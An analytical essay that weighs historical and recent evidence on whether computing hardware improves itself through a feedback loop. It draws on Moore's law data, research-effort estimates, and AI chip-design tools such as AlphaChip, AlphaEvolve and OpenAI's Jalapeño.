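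Real computers from 2018 had many more cores than those from 2008, but each core ran at a similar clock speed, so they would not have provided a hundredfold increase in serial speed either.

### The stall in serial speed

Between 1986 and 2003, the clock speed of Intel's processors rose 200-fold and their performance on a standard test 1,000-fold, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). Software got faster every year without anyone rewriting it. Dennard scaling made this possible. Under this rule, which the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues set out in 1974, smaller transistors each use less power, so a chip of a given size can hold more of them without running hotter.

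The rule broke down in the mid-2000s. Very small transistors leak current and stop working properly below a certain voltage, so their power consumption no longer fell as fast as their size. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the practical limit on clock speed at around 4 gigahertz. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Chip-makers still had more transistors to work with and used them to put several cores on each chip.

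This is close to a natural experiment, because engineers' computers stopped gaining much serial speed for reasons unrelated to how chips are designed. If progress in chips depended on ever-higher serial speed, it should have slowed.

Chip progress didn't slow as soon as clock speeds stalled. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using Fairchild Semiconductor's chips for the early years and Intel's after that. They found that density grew in waves, and in their model the last wave reached half its final level in about 2008, four years after Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz processor. They also found that miniaturisation had been slowing since about 2000, but the stall can't have caused that slowdown because it came later. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, found that the number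 of transistors per processor was still on its exponential path more than a decade after the stall.

A clearer slowdown came after 2011. According to *Economics after Moore's Law*, the cost per transistor began falling more slowly, and Intel lengthened its development cycle from two years to three. The usual explanation is the rising cost of research and factories. But slower growth in serial speed could also have contributed after a delay, since a manufacturing process takes years to develop. This is hard to rule out with only one such event to study.

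Transistor density is also a poor measure of how fast designers work. Pillai (2013) attributes much of the progress in microprocessors to equipment companies such as ASML and Nikon, whose new machines let chip-makers produce smaller transistors. These machines could keep density rising on schedule even if designers struggled to use the extra transistors well.

### What parallel computing does to the inference

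Serial speed stalled, but the total amount of computing kept growing because companies could still buy more cores, as Intel did on a huge scale. The evidence from density therefore counts against the idea that chip progress needs ever-higher serial speed. It can't show what would happen if the total supply of computing stopped growing.

Multicore chips are often less effective when a single program has to split its work into parallel parts, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018). *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023) reports that firms whose software was badly suited to multicore chips benefited much less from hardware improvements after the switch to those chips.

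Yudkowsky asked Harris whether Moore's law would slow down now that Intel could no longer count on rising serial speed. Harris thought Intel could keep most of the benefit of growing computing power for about another ten years, because known kinds of simulation divide well among many cores. But he expected the shift to parallel computing to hinder the invention of new kinds of simulation, because parallel programs are harder to change. He couldn't give an example, which makes this part of his argument difficult to test.

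Another commenter objected to the idea that computing power sets the pace. If chip simulation can't run in parallel, the stall in serial speed should have broken Moore's law, and if it can, companies should be able to beat Moore's law by buying more computers. Avoiding both outcomes would have required parallel software to improve at exactly the rate needed to replace the lost gains in serial speed, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

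In a later forum argument over Harris's comments, a defender of the simulation bottleneck replied that no coincidence was needed. He argued that Moore's law was a shared business plan for the industry, and that companies bought just enough computing to keep to the schedule at the lowest cost. That is a plausible account of how companies behave, but accepting it means giving up most of the original claim. If Intel could have designed chips faster by buying more servers and chose not to, something else was limiting the pace, perhaps the equipment or the customers. In a similar discussion, a programmer who wrote design software insisted that its running time was a major bottleneck for his users. He may well have been right, but engineers can lose hours every day waiting for a program even if its speed doesn't determine when the next generation of chips arrives.

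### What more computing bought in other fields

Fields where the results are easier to measure provide better evidence. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses decades of data on computing power and performance in five such fields. In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power was followed by roughly the same improvement in performance.

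| Field | Improvement with 10 times the computing | Share of variation that computing explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

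The reason for these diminishing returns is fairly clear in some of these fields. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times the computation. A chess program that considers ten possible moves at each turn has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead.

Thompson and colleagues also calculated elasticities, which ranged from about 0.02 for weather forecasts a week ahead to 0.11 for oil exploration. Their figure for both chess and Go was 0.05, so 100 times the computing power would improve the result by about 26%. The choice of scale matters here too. The elasticity for chess is about 0.6 if performance is measured by the odds of winning, which a gain of 242 Elo points multiplies by about four. Temperature errors are easier to interpret, and ten times the computing power makes the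 error in three-day forecasts about 8% smaller.

Some of these results rest on little data. Protein folding has only five data points, and the oil result comes from one company, BP, because Thompson and colleagues excluded three others whose data were too sparse or unreliable. The BP figure also sets aside the general trend for oil to become harder to find. Better software usually arrived along with more computing, so the correlations partly reflect the effect of software. Thompson and colleagues rely on tests within the fields for evidence that computing causes improvement. For example, the American weather agency NOAA can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one to see whether twice the computing would improve it. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't confirm the size of the effect in the table.

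The five fields don't include chip design, and these elasticities measure the quality of a result, not how quickly it arrives. Still, similar diminishing returns seem likely in chip design, because chip designers also divide objects into small blocks and search enormous numbers of possibilities. Even with a small elasticity, computing can account for most of a field's progress if computing power grows enough. This happened in weather forecasting, where NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017.

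Cutting back on computing is probably more dangerous for a chip designer than for a weather forecaster. By the same fit, a weather service with a hundredth of the computing power would still produce three-day forecasts, with errors about 18% larger, but a chip with a few undetected errors may not work at all. This difference is another reason to doubt Yudkowsky's 19 months.

### If the researchers ran on the chips

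Yudkowsky contrasted Intel with an imaginary case in which the feedback would be very strong. In it, the engineers are uploads, human minds that run as software on the chips their company makes, so a faster chip speeds up the engineers as well as their tools.

Let s be the speed of computers and t calendar time, where one unit of time is how long speed takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). If speed doubles every 18 months, one unit is about 26 months. Moore's law for ordinary engineers is then s = e^t. Yudkowsky assumed that progress depends on y, the time the researchers themselves have experienced, so that s = e^y. For ordinary people y and t are the same, so past data fit both versions of the law equally well.

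For uploads they differ. Researchers running at speed s experience s units of time for every unit on the calendar:

dy/dt = s = e^y

Rearranging this gives e^(−y) dy = dt. If y = 0 when t = 0, integrating both sides gives

y = −ln(1 − t) and s = 1/(1 − t)

The first doubling takes 13 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite at t = 1, about 26 months after the start. In terms of the growth rule, ds/dt = e^y × dy/dt = s², so the loop strength is 2.

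In the windfall test, if these researchers received chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would become 64 times faster in calendar time. Yudkowsky guessed that a slightly larger windfall would speed up the real Intel by only 6%.

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on these questions, objected to calling this "recursion". He argued that if the word means accelerating growth, it is an open question whether sped-up researchers would produce it. If it only means a loop of factors that reinforce each other, such loops exist without acceleration. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a change to a system, from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), and that the changed system could be slower if F had diminishing returns. Hanson pointed out that no such equation appeared in the Intel example, and he couldn't tell where a "fractional" effect ended and a "tremendous" one began. His complaint was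 fair, and loop strength avoids the problem because it is a number. Both men could have accepted a low value for Intel and 2 for the uploads.

Hanson also complained that the model left out things that even simple models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky did list many of its assumptions, and called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes that customers and investors run on the chips too, so demand and money keep pace with the engineers. It also assumes that robots with fast sensors and hands carry out the experiments and the building work, and that progress doesn't run into physical limits. Yudkowsky said that if the robots turned out to be the slowest part, their rate of progress should replace that of the chips in the equation.

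Even very fast robots, though, couldn't speed up the chemistry inside a fab. Suppose each doubling needs one 14-week pass of wafers through the fab, and only the other 14.8 of the original 18 months shrink as the researchers speed up. If their speed doubles each time a new generation arrives, the first four doublings take 18, 10.6, 6.9 and 5.1 months, and no later doubling takes less than about 3.2 months. Growth then settles into an ordinary exponential, five or six times as fast as before, with a loop strength of 1. New lithography machines and new fabs take much longer than 14 weeks, so the actual minimum would probably be higher.

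## Does the long record of exponential growth show that computing speed feeds on itself?

Computers have become cheaper and faster at a roughly exponential rate for about 80 years. This record doesn't prove that computers help build their successors. A feedback loop with a strength of 1 would produce that kind of growth, but so would other processes, including some in which engineers don't use computers.

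### The price of a calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) contains the longest price series, covering 253 devices from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus measures computing power relative to one person calculating by hand, who needs about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. By 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

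No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus combined several. He used the time for an addition in the early years, then a formula that included memory and other features, then standard test programs. Errors could have built up where the measures were joined, so he checked the result by having a modern PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that test, the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. His combined series gave 410 billion, which is very close for a comparison over such a range.

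Nordhaus reports growth in logarithmic rates, where 69% a year means the price halves every year. The halving times below are calculated from his rates.

| Period | Fall in price per year (logarithmic) | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
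| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

The trend broke around 1944, when electronics began to replace moving parts. In the next ten years the price of computing fell faster than in any of the following three decades, although the engineers who built the new machines had hardly any computers to work with. Rapid exponential progress therefore began without much help from computers.

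From 1945 to 1985, the price of computing fell by a factor of about two million, but the yearly rate of decline halved. A loop stronger than 1 would have made that rate rise if everything else had stayed the same. The rate jumped after 1985, which looks more like such a loop, but it slipped again in the following decade. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. No single loop strength fits the whole table unless the other inputs changed a lot.

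Other long series show a similar average rate. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the future of AI, compared three and found a tenfold gain every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly once new types of chips and cloud computing were counted. But the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s, while chip designers had more computing power than ever.

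Transistor counts grew more steadily, doubling about every two years from 1971, or 35% a year in logarithmic terms. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply, so much of the gain came from something other than extra transistors.

### Time, production or better computers

If the price of computing falls at a steady rate m because science in general advances steadily, then after time t the price is proportional to e^(−mt). In a loop of strength 1, computing power for a given price grows as e^(kt), so the price of a calculation falls as e^(−kt). If m and k are equal, the two curves are identical.

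Production can generate the same curve. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, as people now call it, says that

C = bX^(−w)

where C is the cost of one unit, X is the total number produced so far, b is a constant and w measures how fast producers learn. If yearly production grows as e^(gt), the running total soon grows as e^(gt) too, because adding up an exponential gives another exponential. Substituting this for X, and absorbing any constant factor into b, gives

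C = b(e^(gt))^(−w) = be^(−wgt)

As a made-up example, suppose production doubles every year (g = 0.69) and each doubling cuts the cost by 29% (w = 0.5). Then wg is about 0.35 and the cost halves every two years. Someone who saw only the cost curve couldn't tell whether the decline came from experience in production, the passage of time or better computers.

To separate the explanations, we need cases where production did not grow at a steady exponential rate. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws on cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They fitted each law to the data up to some past date and checked how well it predicted later costs. Wright's law did best, but a simple exponential decline over time came close. Production of most of these technologies had grown almost exponentially, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts.

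The result is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs cause some of the growth in production. None of the six laws included the computers that engineers use, so the comparison couldn't reveal the effect of those computers.

Mechanical calculators show that increasing production isn't enough by itself to make calculation much cheaper. According to Nordhaus, manufacturers had made about 1,500 by 1890 and 910,000 by 1920, some 600 times as many. Yet the cost of the same amount of calculation fell only from $146 on the typical late-19th-century device to $92 on the typical device of 1900–1939. If production caused the whole decline, w was about 0.07, and each doubling cut the cost by only 5%. The periods don't match exactly, and the costs include labour, which calculator makers could do little about.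 Still, the decline was much slower than the later one, which a new technology brought about.

### How much research Moore's law has needed

Another approach is to measure the work that went into the improvement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) for semiconductors, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. For semiconductors, they added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers worldwide, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. If that average income is $100,000, a company that spends $10 million on research counts as having 100 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

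By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The published version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), puts the increase at "more than 18 times". Over the same period, transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year. If a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed growth rate, 18 times as many should have raised that rate 18-fold.

This is fairly strong evidence that chip progress didn't sustain itself, because the industry had to keep expanding its research. How much it expanded is less certain. Companies that have since disappeared may be missing from the early data, which would exaggerate the increase. Research also serves purposes other than density, such as saving energy or defending a market position. If these took a growing share of the spending, research on density grew less than 18-fold.

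Bloom and colleagues assume that the growth rate stayed constant. They point out that any slowdown would strengthen their conclusion, since more research would then be producing less growth. If chip companies spent only enough to keep to Moore's schedule, the industry might have been able to go faster, but the figures still measure what it cost to keep that pace.

### The break-even point

The return to research is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort on it. For transistor counts, this is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5, so the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

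To see what this means for a feedback loop, let S be computing power, as before, and R research effort. Bloom and colleagues use an equation that, in this notation, is

dS/dt = aRS^(1−β)

Here a is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, aRS^(−β). For this rate to stay constant, R must grow β times as fast as S. In the data, R grew 6.8/35 times as fast, so β is about 0.2, which is one divided by the return to research.

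With R fixed, this is the growth rule from earlier, with a loop strength of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the industry stopped expanding its research, growth would start at 35% a year and take about 14 years to fall by half, by which time chips would have 32 times as many transistors. That is much faster than the nearly linear growth that CITP thought possible. Growth would also slow less with each doubling than it does elsewhere in the economy. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and at up to 7.2 for corn. Cunningham and colleagues apply the phrase "well below 1" to both farming and semiconductors, but it fits corn much better than chips.

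Now suppose that better computers make researchers more productive, so that a 1% rise in computing power acts like an h% rise in research effort. R is then proportional to S^h, and the loop strength becomes

p = 1 − β + h

This reaches 1 when h equals β, so a self-sustaining hardware loop would need effective research effort to rise by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in computing power.

The answer depends on which research counts. The first three columns below come from Bloom and colleagues, and the last two follow from them.

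| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Return to research | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| Only the share matching semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 | 0.14 |
| Broad count, less weight on conglomerates and newer specialists | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 | 0.39 |

The Intel figure is misleading because in 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, and it relied on what others had discovered. The other three figures are reasonably close together. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number would less than double progress. When Bloom and colleagues included this effect, β fell to about 0.15. But the break-even point stays the same, because any extra effort that comes from better computers would involve the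 same duplication.

Changing the measure of computing power makes a bigger difference. By Nordhaus's figures, price-performance improved by an average of about 52% a year between 1975 and 2006. Dividing that by the same 6.8% gives a return of nearly 8 and a break-even point of 0.13. But computer architects and programmers also helped improve price-performance, and the research total leaves out most of their work.

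### What the measured 0.2 already includes

The calculation so far treats help from computers as something new, but chip engineers have used computers for most of the period since 1971. The research total includes the money spent on those computers, but dividing it by wages ignores the fact that a dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971.

So if better computers made engineers more productive, the industry needed 18 times the research effort even with that gain, and the measured β of 0.2 already includes it. For example, suppose the underlying difficulty was 0.3 and computers offset 0.1 of it. Research effort would have had to grow by the same amount as with a difficulty of 0.2 and no contribution from computers.

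This makes break-even harder to reach than it looks. The total loop strength of about 0.8 already includes the effect of engineers' computers, so that effect would have to increase by about 0.2 from its level between 1971 and 2014. Giving engineers faster machines in the same way as before would leave the loop strength at about 0.8.

### Whether engineers' computers come near break-even

An elasticity of 0.2 would be high for a tool. It would mean that 100 times the computing power lets engineers do the work of 2.5 times as many engineers, since 100^0.2 is about 2.5. If they did the same work as before, only faster, Amdahl's law implies that a project would have to start out spending about 61% of its time waiting for computers. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implied an elasticity of about 0.012, and Thompson and colleagues found elasticities of 0.02 to 0.11 in other fields. Harris thought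 the relationship was close to linear, which implies an elasticity far above 0.2, at least for design.

A chip company could measure how much computing power helps its engineers by giving similar teams different amounts of it and comparing how much finished work they produce. It could also publish the share of its research budget that goes to computing. If the company spends its money well, and if engineers and computers combine in a simple way, each input's share of the budget is roughly its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. A computing share of 2% would suggest a small effect, and 20% a substantial one. The share would have to rise over time to show that the feedback loop was getting stronger.

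Another sign is whether equipment sits idle, as Yudkowsky (2013) suggests in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on how much an AI could gain by using its abilities to improve itself. Laboratories that close at night so that their researchers can sleep must be limited mostly by the researchers, whereas astronomers, who schedule every minute of telescope time, are limited more by their telescopes. Chip companies look more like the astronomers, because fabs run around the clock and Intel's design computers have little spare capacity. Busy computers are only weak evidence of a strong loop, though, because a company that bought just enough computers for its needs would also keep them busy.

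Physical limits may make break-even harder to reach in future. The return of 5 is an average for 1971–2014, and most of the progress in that period came from shrinking transistors. The narrowest lines on Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, were about 10,000 nanometres wide, and the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats roughly every half a nanometre. Even if a transistor could work at that size, line width could halve only about 14 times, which would double density 28 times. At one doubling every two years from 1971, the last would come in 2027.

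Engineers can get around this for a while by stacking transistors or finding better designs. But if each improvement takes more research than the last, the return falls and the break-even point rises. At a return of 2, for example, a self-sustaining loop would need an elasticity of 0.5.

### Engineers of constant speed

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also draws the opposite lesson from Moore's law. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the law unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards. He argued that human engineers, whose brains work at a constant speed, had produced the historical pace, so engineers who think much faster should speed it up.

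Yudkowsky imagines an opponent objecting that nobody can observe "difficulty" or "knowledge", and that the number of transistors per year is the only solid data. He answers with an extreme case. A mind running a million times as fast as a human would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if it still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. The objection is also weaker now that Bloom and colleagues have measured research effort.

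Yudkowsky also argues that if difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made less than exponential progress, which contradicts the record. This doesn't follow, because the number of researchers grew. In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, which kept growth fairly steady even with a β of 3.4. If those researchers became 1% faster for each 1% of progress, the loop strength would be 1 − 3.4 + 1 = −1.4, and growth would still slow. The same calculation for chips gives 1 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.8, close to the 2 in Yudkowsky's case of researchers who run on their own chips. So his argument isn't true in general, but it holds for semiconductors as long as their return to research stays near 5 and faster thinking is enough to speed up the whole process.

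Making engineers faster might even help more than adding engineers. Yudkowsky notes that Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research, could have afforded to double its research staff but didn't. He takes this as a sign that many discoveries have to come one after another. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

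Tyler objected to treating engineers as constant. He argued that Moore's law depended on people, culture, machines and software, and that only the people had stayed roughly the same. Engineers had used better computers throughout, so he thought the historical curve already included the feedback from faster computers, and he saw no reason to expect progress to rise above that curve. Another commenter repeatedly asked him which equation this would change, but got no answer.

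Tyler is right that the past figures include help from better computers, which is why a break-even of 0.2 has to come from additional help. Yudkowsky concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that chips with over two billion transistors can't be designed without computers. But Tyler's conclusion only holds if computers keep helping in the same way. Throughout the period Bloom and colleagues studied, people still decided what to try and interpreted the results. If computers start doing that work too, h could become much larger than in the past, and the old curve would be a poor guide to future growth.

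By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected this feedback to happen first in hardware. At 17, he had asked what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research, but he later thought an AI would gain more by improving its algorithms and spreading to existing machines. He expected an AI to build new chip factories only after it ran out of better options, because building them was slow and so offered "such a low interest rate".

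## Can AI running on today's chips design better ones?

Ordinary design software speeds up calculations, but engineers decide what to calculate and what to do with the results. AI can take over some of those decisions. It can write a circuit description, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, so extra computing power acts more like extra engineers. That could raise the contribution of computers above its historical level, and the hardware loop would need that increase to sustain itself.

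### AlphaChip and the placing of blocks

A chip's layout has large blocks, mostly memories, with millions of tiny logic cells between them. Engineers traditionally placed the large blocks by hand, because moving one affects everything around it. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns to place these blocks by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. It places one block at a time on a grid. Conventional software then fills in the small cells, and a program scores the result by the estimated length and crowding of the wires. The system adjusts its neural network to make high-scoring placements more likely. The network trains on earlier designs first, so it doesn't start each new one from scratch.

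Google claimed that AlphaChip could produce a layout in six hours that matches or beats one that takes people months, The Verge reported in *Google is using AI to design its next generation of AI chips*. In 2024 Google said it had used AlphaChip in three generations of its TPU accelerators. In the latest, Trillium, AlphaChip placed 25 blocks, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in Google's engineers' layouts. In the earlier example of a 3-gigahertz chip, wires take up 100 of the 333 picoseconds in a tick, so making them 6.2% shorter would save about 6 picoseconds, or 2% of the tick.

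Other researchers disputed whether AlphaChip was better than existing methods. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego published a test of it, after rebuilding parts that Google hadn't released. In most of their comparisons, a commercial program and simulated annealing produced better layouts than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones.

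Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 that this wasn't a test of their system. They said the San Diego group hadn't first trained it on older blocks, had used a twentieth as many machines to generate trial layouts and half as many GPUs, and had stopped training before it converged. The group's test circuits also came from older manufacturing processes.

These are serious objections, but nobody outside Google can repeat the original comparison, because the TPU blocks are secret. Google's use of the layouts in production shows that its engineers found them good enough to manufacture, but not that a commercial program with the same computing budget would have done worse. But if Google is right that cutting the computing power spoiled the result, good layouts depend on having a lot of computing power, which is the kind of link a feedback loop needs.

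### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on calculating with encrypted data, describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions of the code from a database and uses a language model to change them. It compiles and scores the new versions, then adds only correct ones with top scores to the database. It also keeps some variety among them so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

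People still decide what counts as better, and the method needs an evaluator that can score many candidates quickly. This is easy for code that runs on an existing chip. For a new circuit, the evaluator must use simulation and estimates, because the real chip won't exist for months.

AlphaEvolve has nonetheless changed a real circuit. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it removed unnecessary bits from a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google put the new version into an upcoming TPU, subject to checks that it still worked correctly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs and quotes Dean on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit, possibly the same one, that went into their silicon. Neither announcement gives the size of the gain. The 2026 one also says AlphaEvolve took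 two days to find better rules for what a chip keeps in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

The effects on software are easier to measure. A kernel is a short program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on an accelerator. AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. It found a better way to assign jobs to machines too, which Google DeepMind credits with recovering 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

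This is already a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helps train them, but it is a weak one so far. The world's AI compute has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, or 1% every three days, so a 1% cut in training time is equivalent to about three days of that growth. A hundred gains of 1% would multiply to a factor of 2.7, or about ten months of growth. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how many such gains remain and how quickly AI can find them.

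### Agents that write processors

An agent built on a language model can work on a circuit much as a programmer works on software. But chip-design code has to meet a higher standard, because nobody can patch a finished chip's wiring.

*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, for running such agents with the usual design tools. In one study, agents added features to BOOM, an open-source processor core that can execute instructions out of order to save time. The modified core ran faster than the original and still met its limits on area and clock speed in layout software. It also correctly ran a standard set of test programs totaling more than 25 trillion instructions. Simulating that many instructions in software would be far too slow, so the framework can run long tests on programmable chips.

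People supplied the original processor, the tools and the tests, and blocked the agents from material they could have copied or altered. The evidence comes from simulated hardware and layout software, not from a manufactured chip. The testing is demanding, but it can't rule out rare errors.

Building a whole processor from a specification is harder for an agent than adding to one that works. Cui and colleagues cite a 2026 demonstration by Krishna and colleagues in which agents wrote a five-stage processor from scratch. Such a processor works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different step. The design is common in university courses and far simpler than a modern server processor. This too was a design, and Cui and colleagues count it among the field's early, isolated results.

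In 2023 Shuyao Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that their program had designed a processor in five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The program used a specialised search method rather than a language model. The manufactured chip ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, which dates from 1991.

The same institute is now trying to automate the whole process. In *QiMeng*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) plan a language model trained on chip designs, with one agent for hardware and another for software. They say that public chip-design code for training amounts to terabytes, compared with petabytes of ordinary text, and that language models make occasional mistakes, which are unacceptable in chip verification. Several parts of the system worked by 2025, but they were still in the first of three planned phases and hadn't yet joined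 the parts together.

### How much of OpenAI's chip did AI design?

The most ambitious claim about a chip now being manufactured concerns Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced that it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that OpenAI's models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, puts the usual design time at one and a half to two years. Broadcom, an established chip company, turned OpenAI's design into a manufacturable layout.

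The nine months cover only part of the project. They end at tape-out, when manufacturing starts, although the summary at the top of the announcement says "from design to production". ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an industry conference, counts the nine months from the first circuit code. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months from the hiring of the first engineers. The timeline below combines these accounts with OpenAI's own plans.

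| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | The nine months begin, counting back from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | Engineering samples run AI models in the laboratory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start deployment |
| Late 2027 | Most of the scheduled production |

The path from the start of design to volume production in late 2027 is almost three years, with nine months for design and about two years after tape-out. If AI deserves all the credit for cutting design time from the usual 18–24 months to nine, it shortens the whole path by about 20–30%.

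AI probably doesn't deserve all the credit for the speed. Shilov also points to Broadcom's reuse of existing logic, and OpenAI and Broadcom mention close work between hardware and software teams. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as a sign that AI accelerates chip design, but they add that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic choices and had an excellent team. We can't tell how much AI contributed without a similar team that didn't use it for comparison.

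Claims about AI's improvements to the circuits have become more modest. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By August 2026, according to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI claimed 10% less area for the matrix engine, which does most of the multiplication, and 8% less for the units that apply one instruction to many numbers. ServeTheHome reports a 56% improvement over a human baseline for a single multiplier circuit, but doesn't make clear whether this is in power, speed or area.

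An improvement to one component is a smaller percentage improvement to the whole chip. If the matrix engines covered 40% of the die (an invented share), making them 10% smaller would free 4% of the die. That reduction is worthwhile on an expensive chip, but much smaller than the gain from a new manufacturing process.

According to a summary of Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, human experts had expected many of the optimisations, but the models found about twenty that would have taken people another month. That month, a rough estimate of the time saved, is far less than the gap between nine months and the usual schedule. AI may have saved more time elsewhere. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) also credits AI with faster measurement and verification, but OpenAI hasn't published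 an estimate for those steps.

By OpenAI's measurements, the finished chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparable Nvidia systems. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia chips, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They also point out that Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is a fairer comparison, and it produces about the same output per dollar as Jalapeño. Jalapeño is clearly competitive, but its performance reflects the whole project and is only indirect evidence of how much AI contributed.

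Each generation of chips can also give only limited help in designing the next, because their development overlaps. OpenAI says the second generation is already deep in development and the third is taking shape, although the first, Jalapeño, hasn't entered service. The models that helped design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's chips, and the extra computing power from Jalapeño will arrive too late for most of the work on its immediate successor.

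### Better use of existing chips

A better kernel takes effect as soon as engineers install it on the suitable chips a company already owns, whereas a better chip design must first be manufactured and improves only the chips the company buys afterwards. If a company finds a kernel that makes its whole fleet 5% more productive, it gains the equivalent of 5% more chips within days. If it instead designs a chip that is 20% better, and these chips make up a quarter of its fleet after two years, it has gained the same 5% by then.

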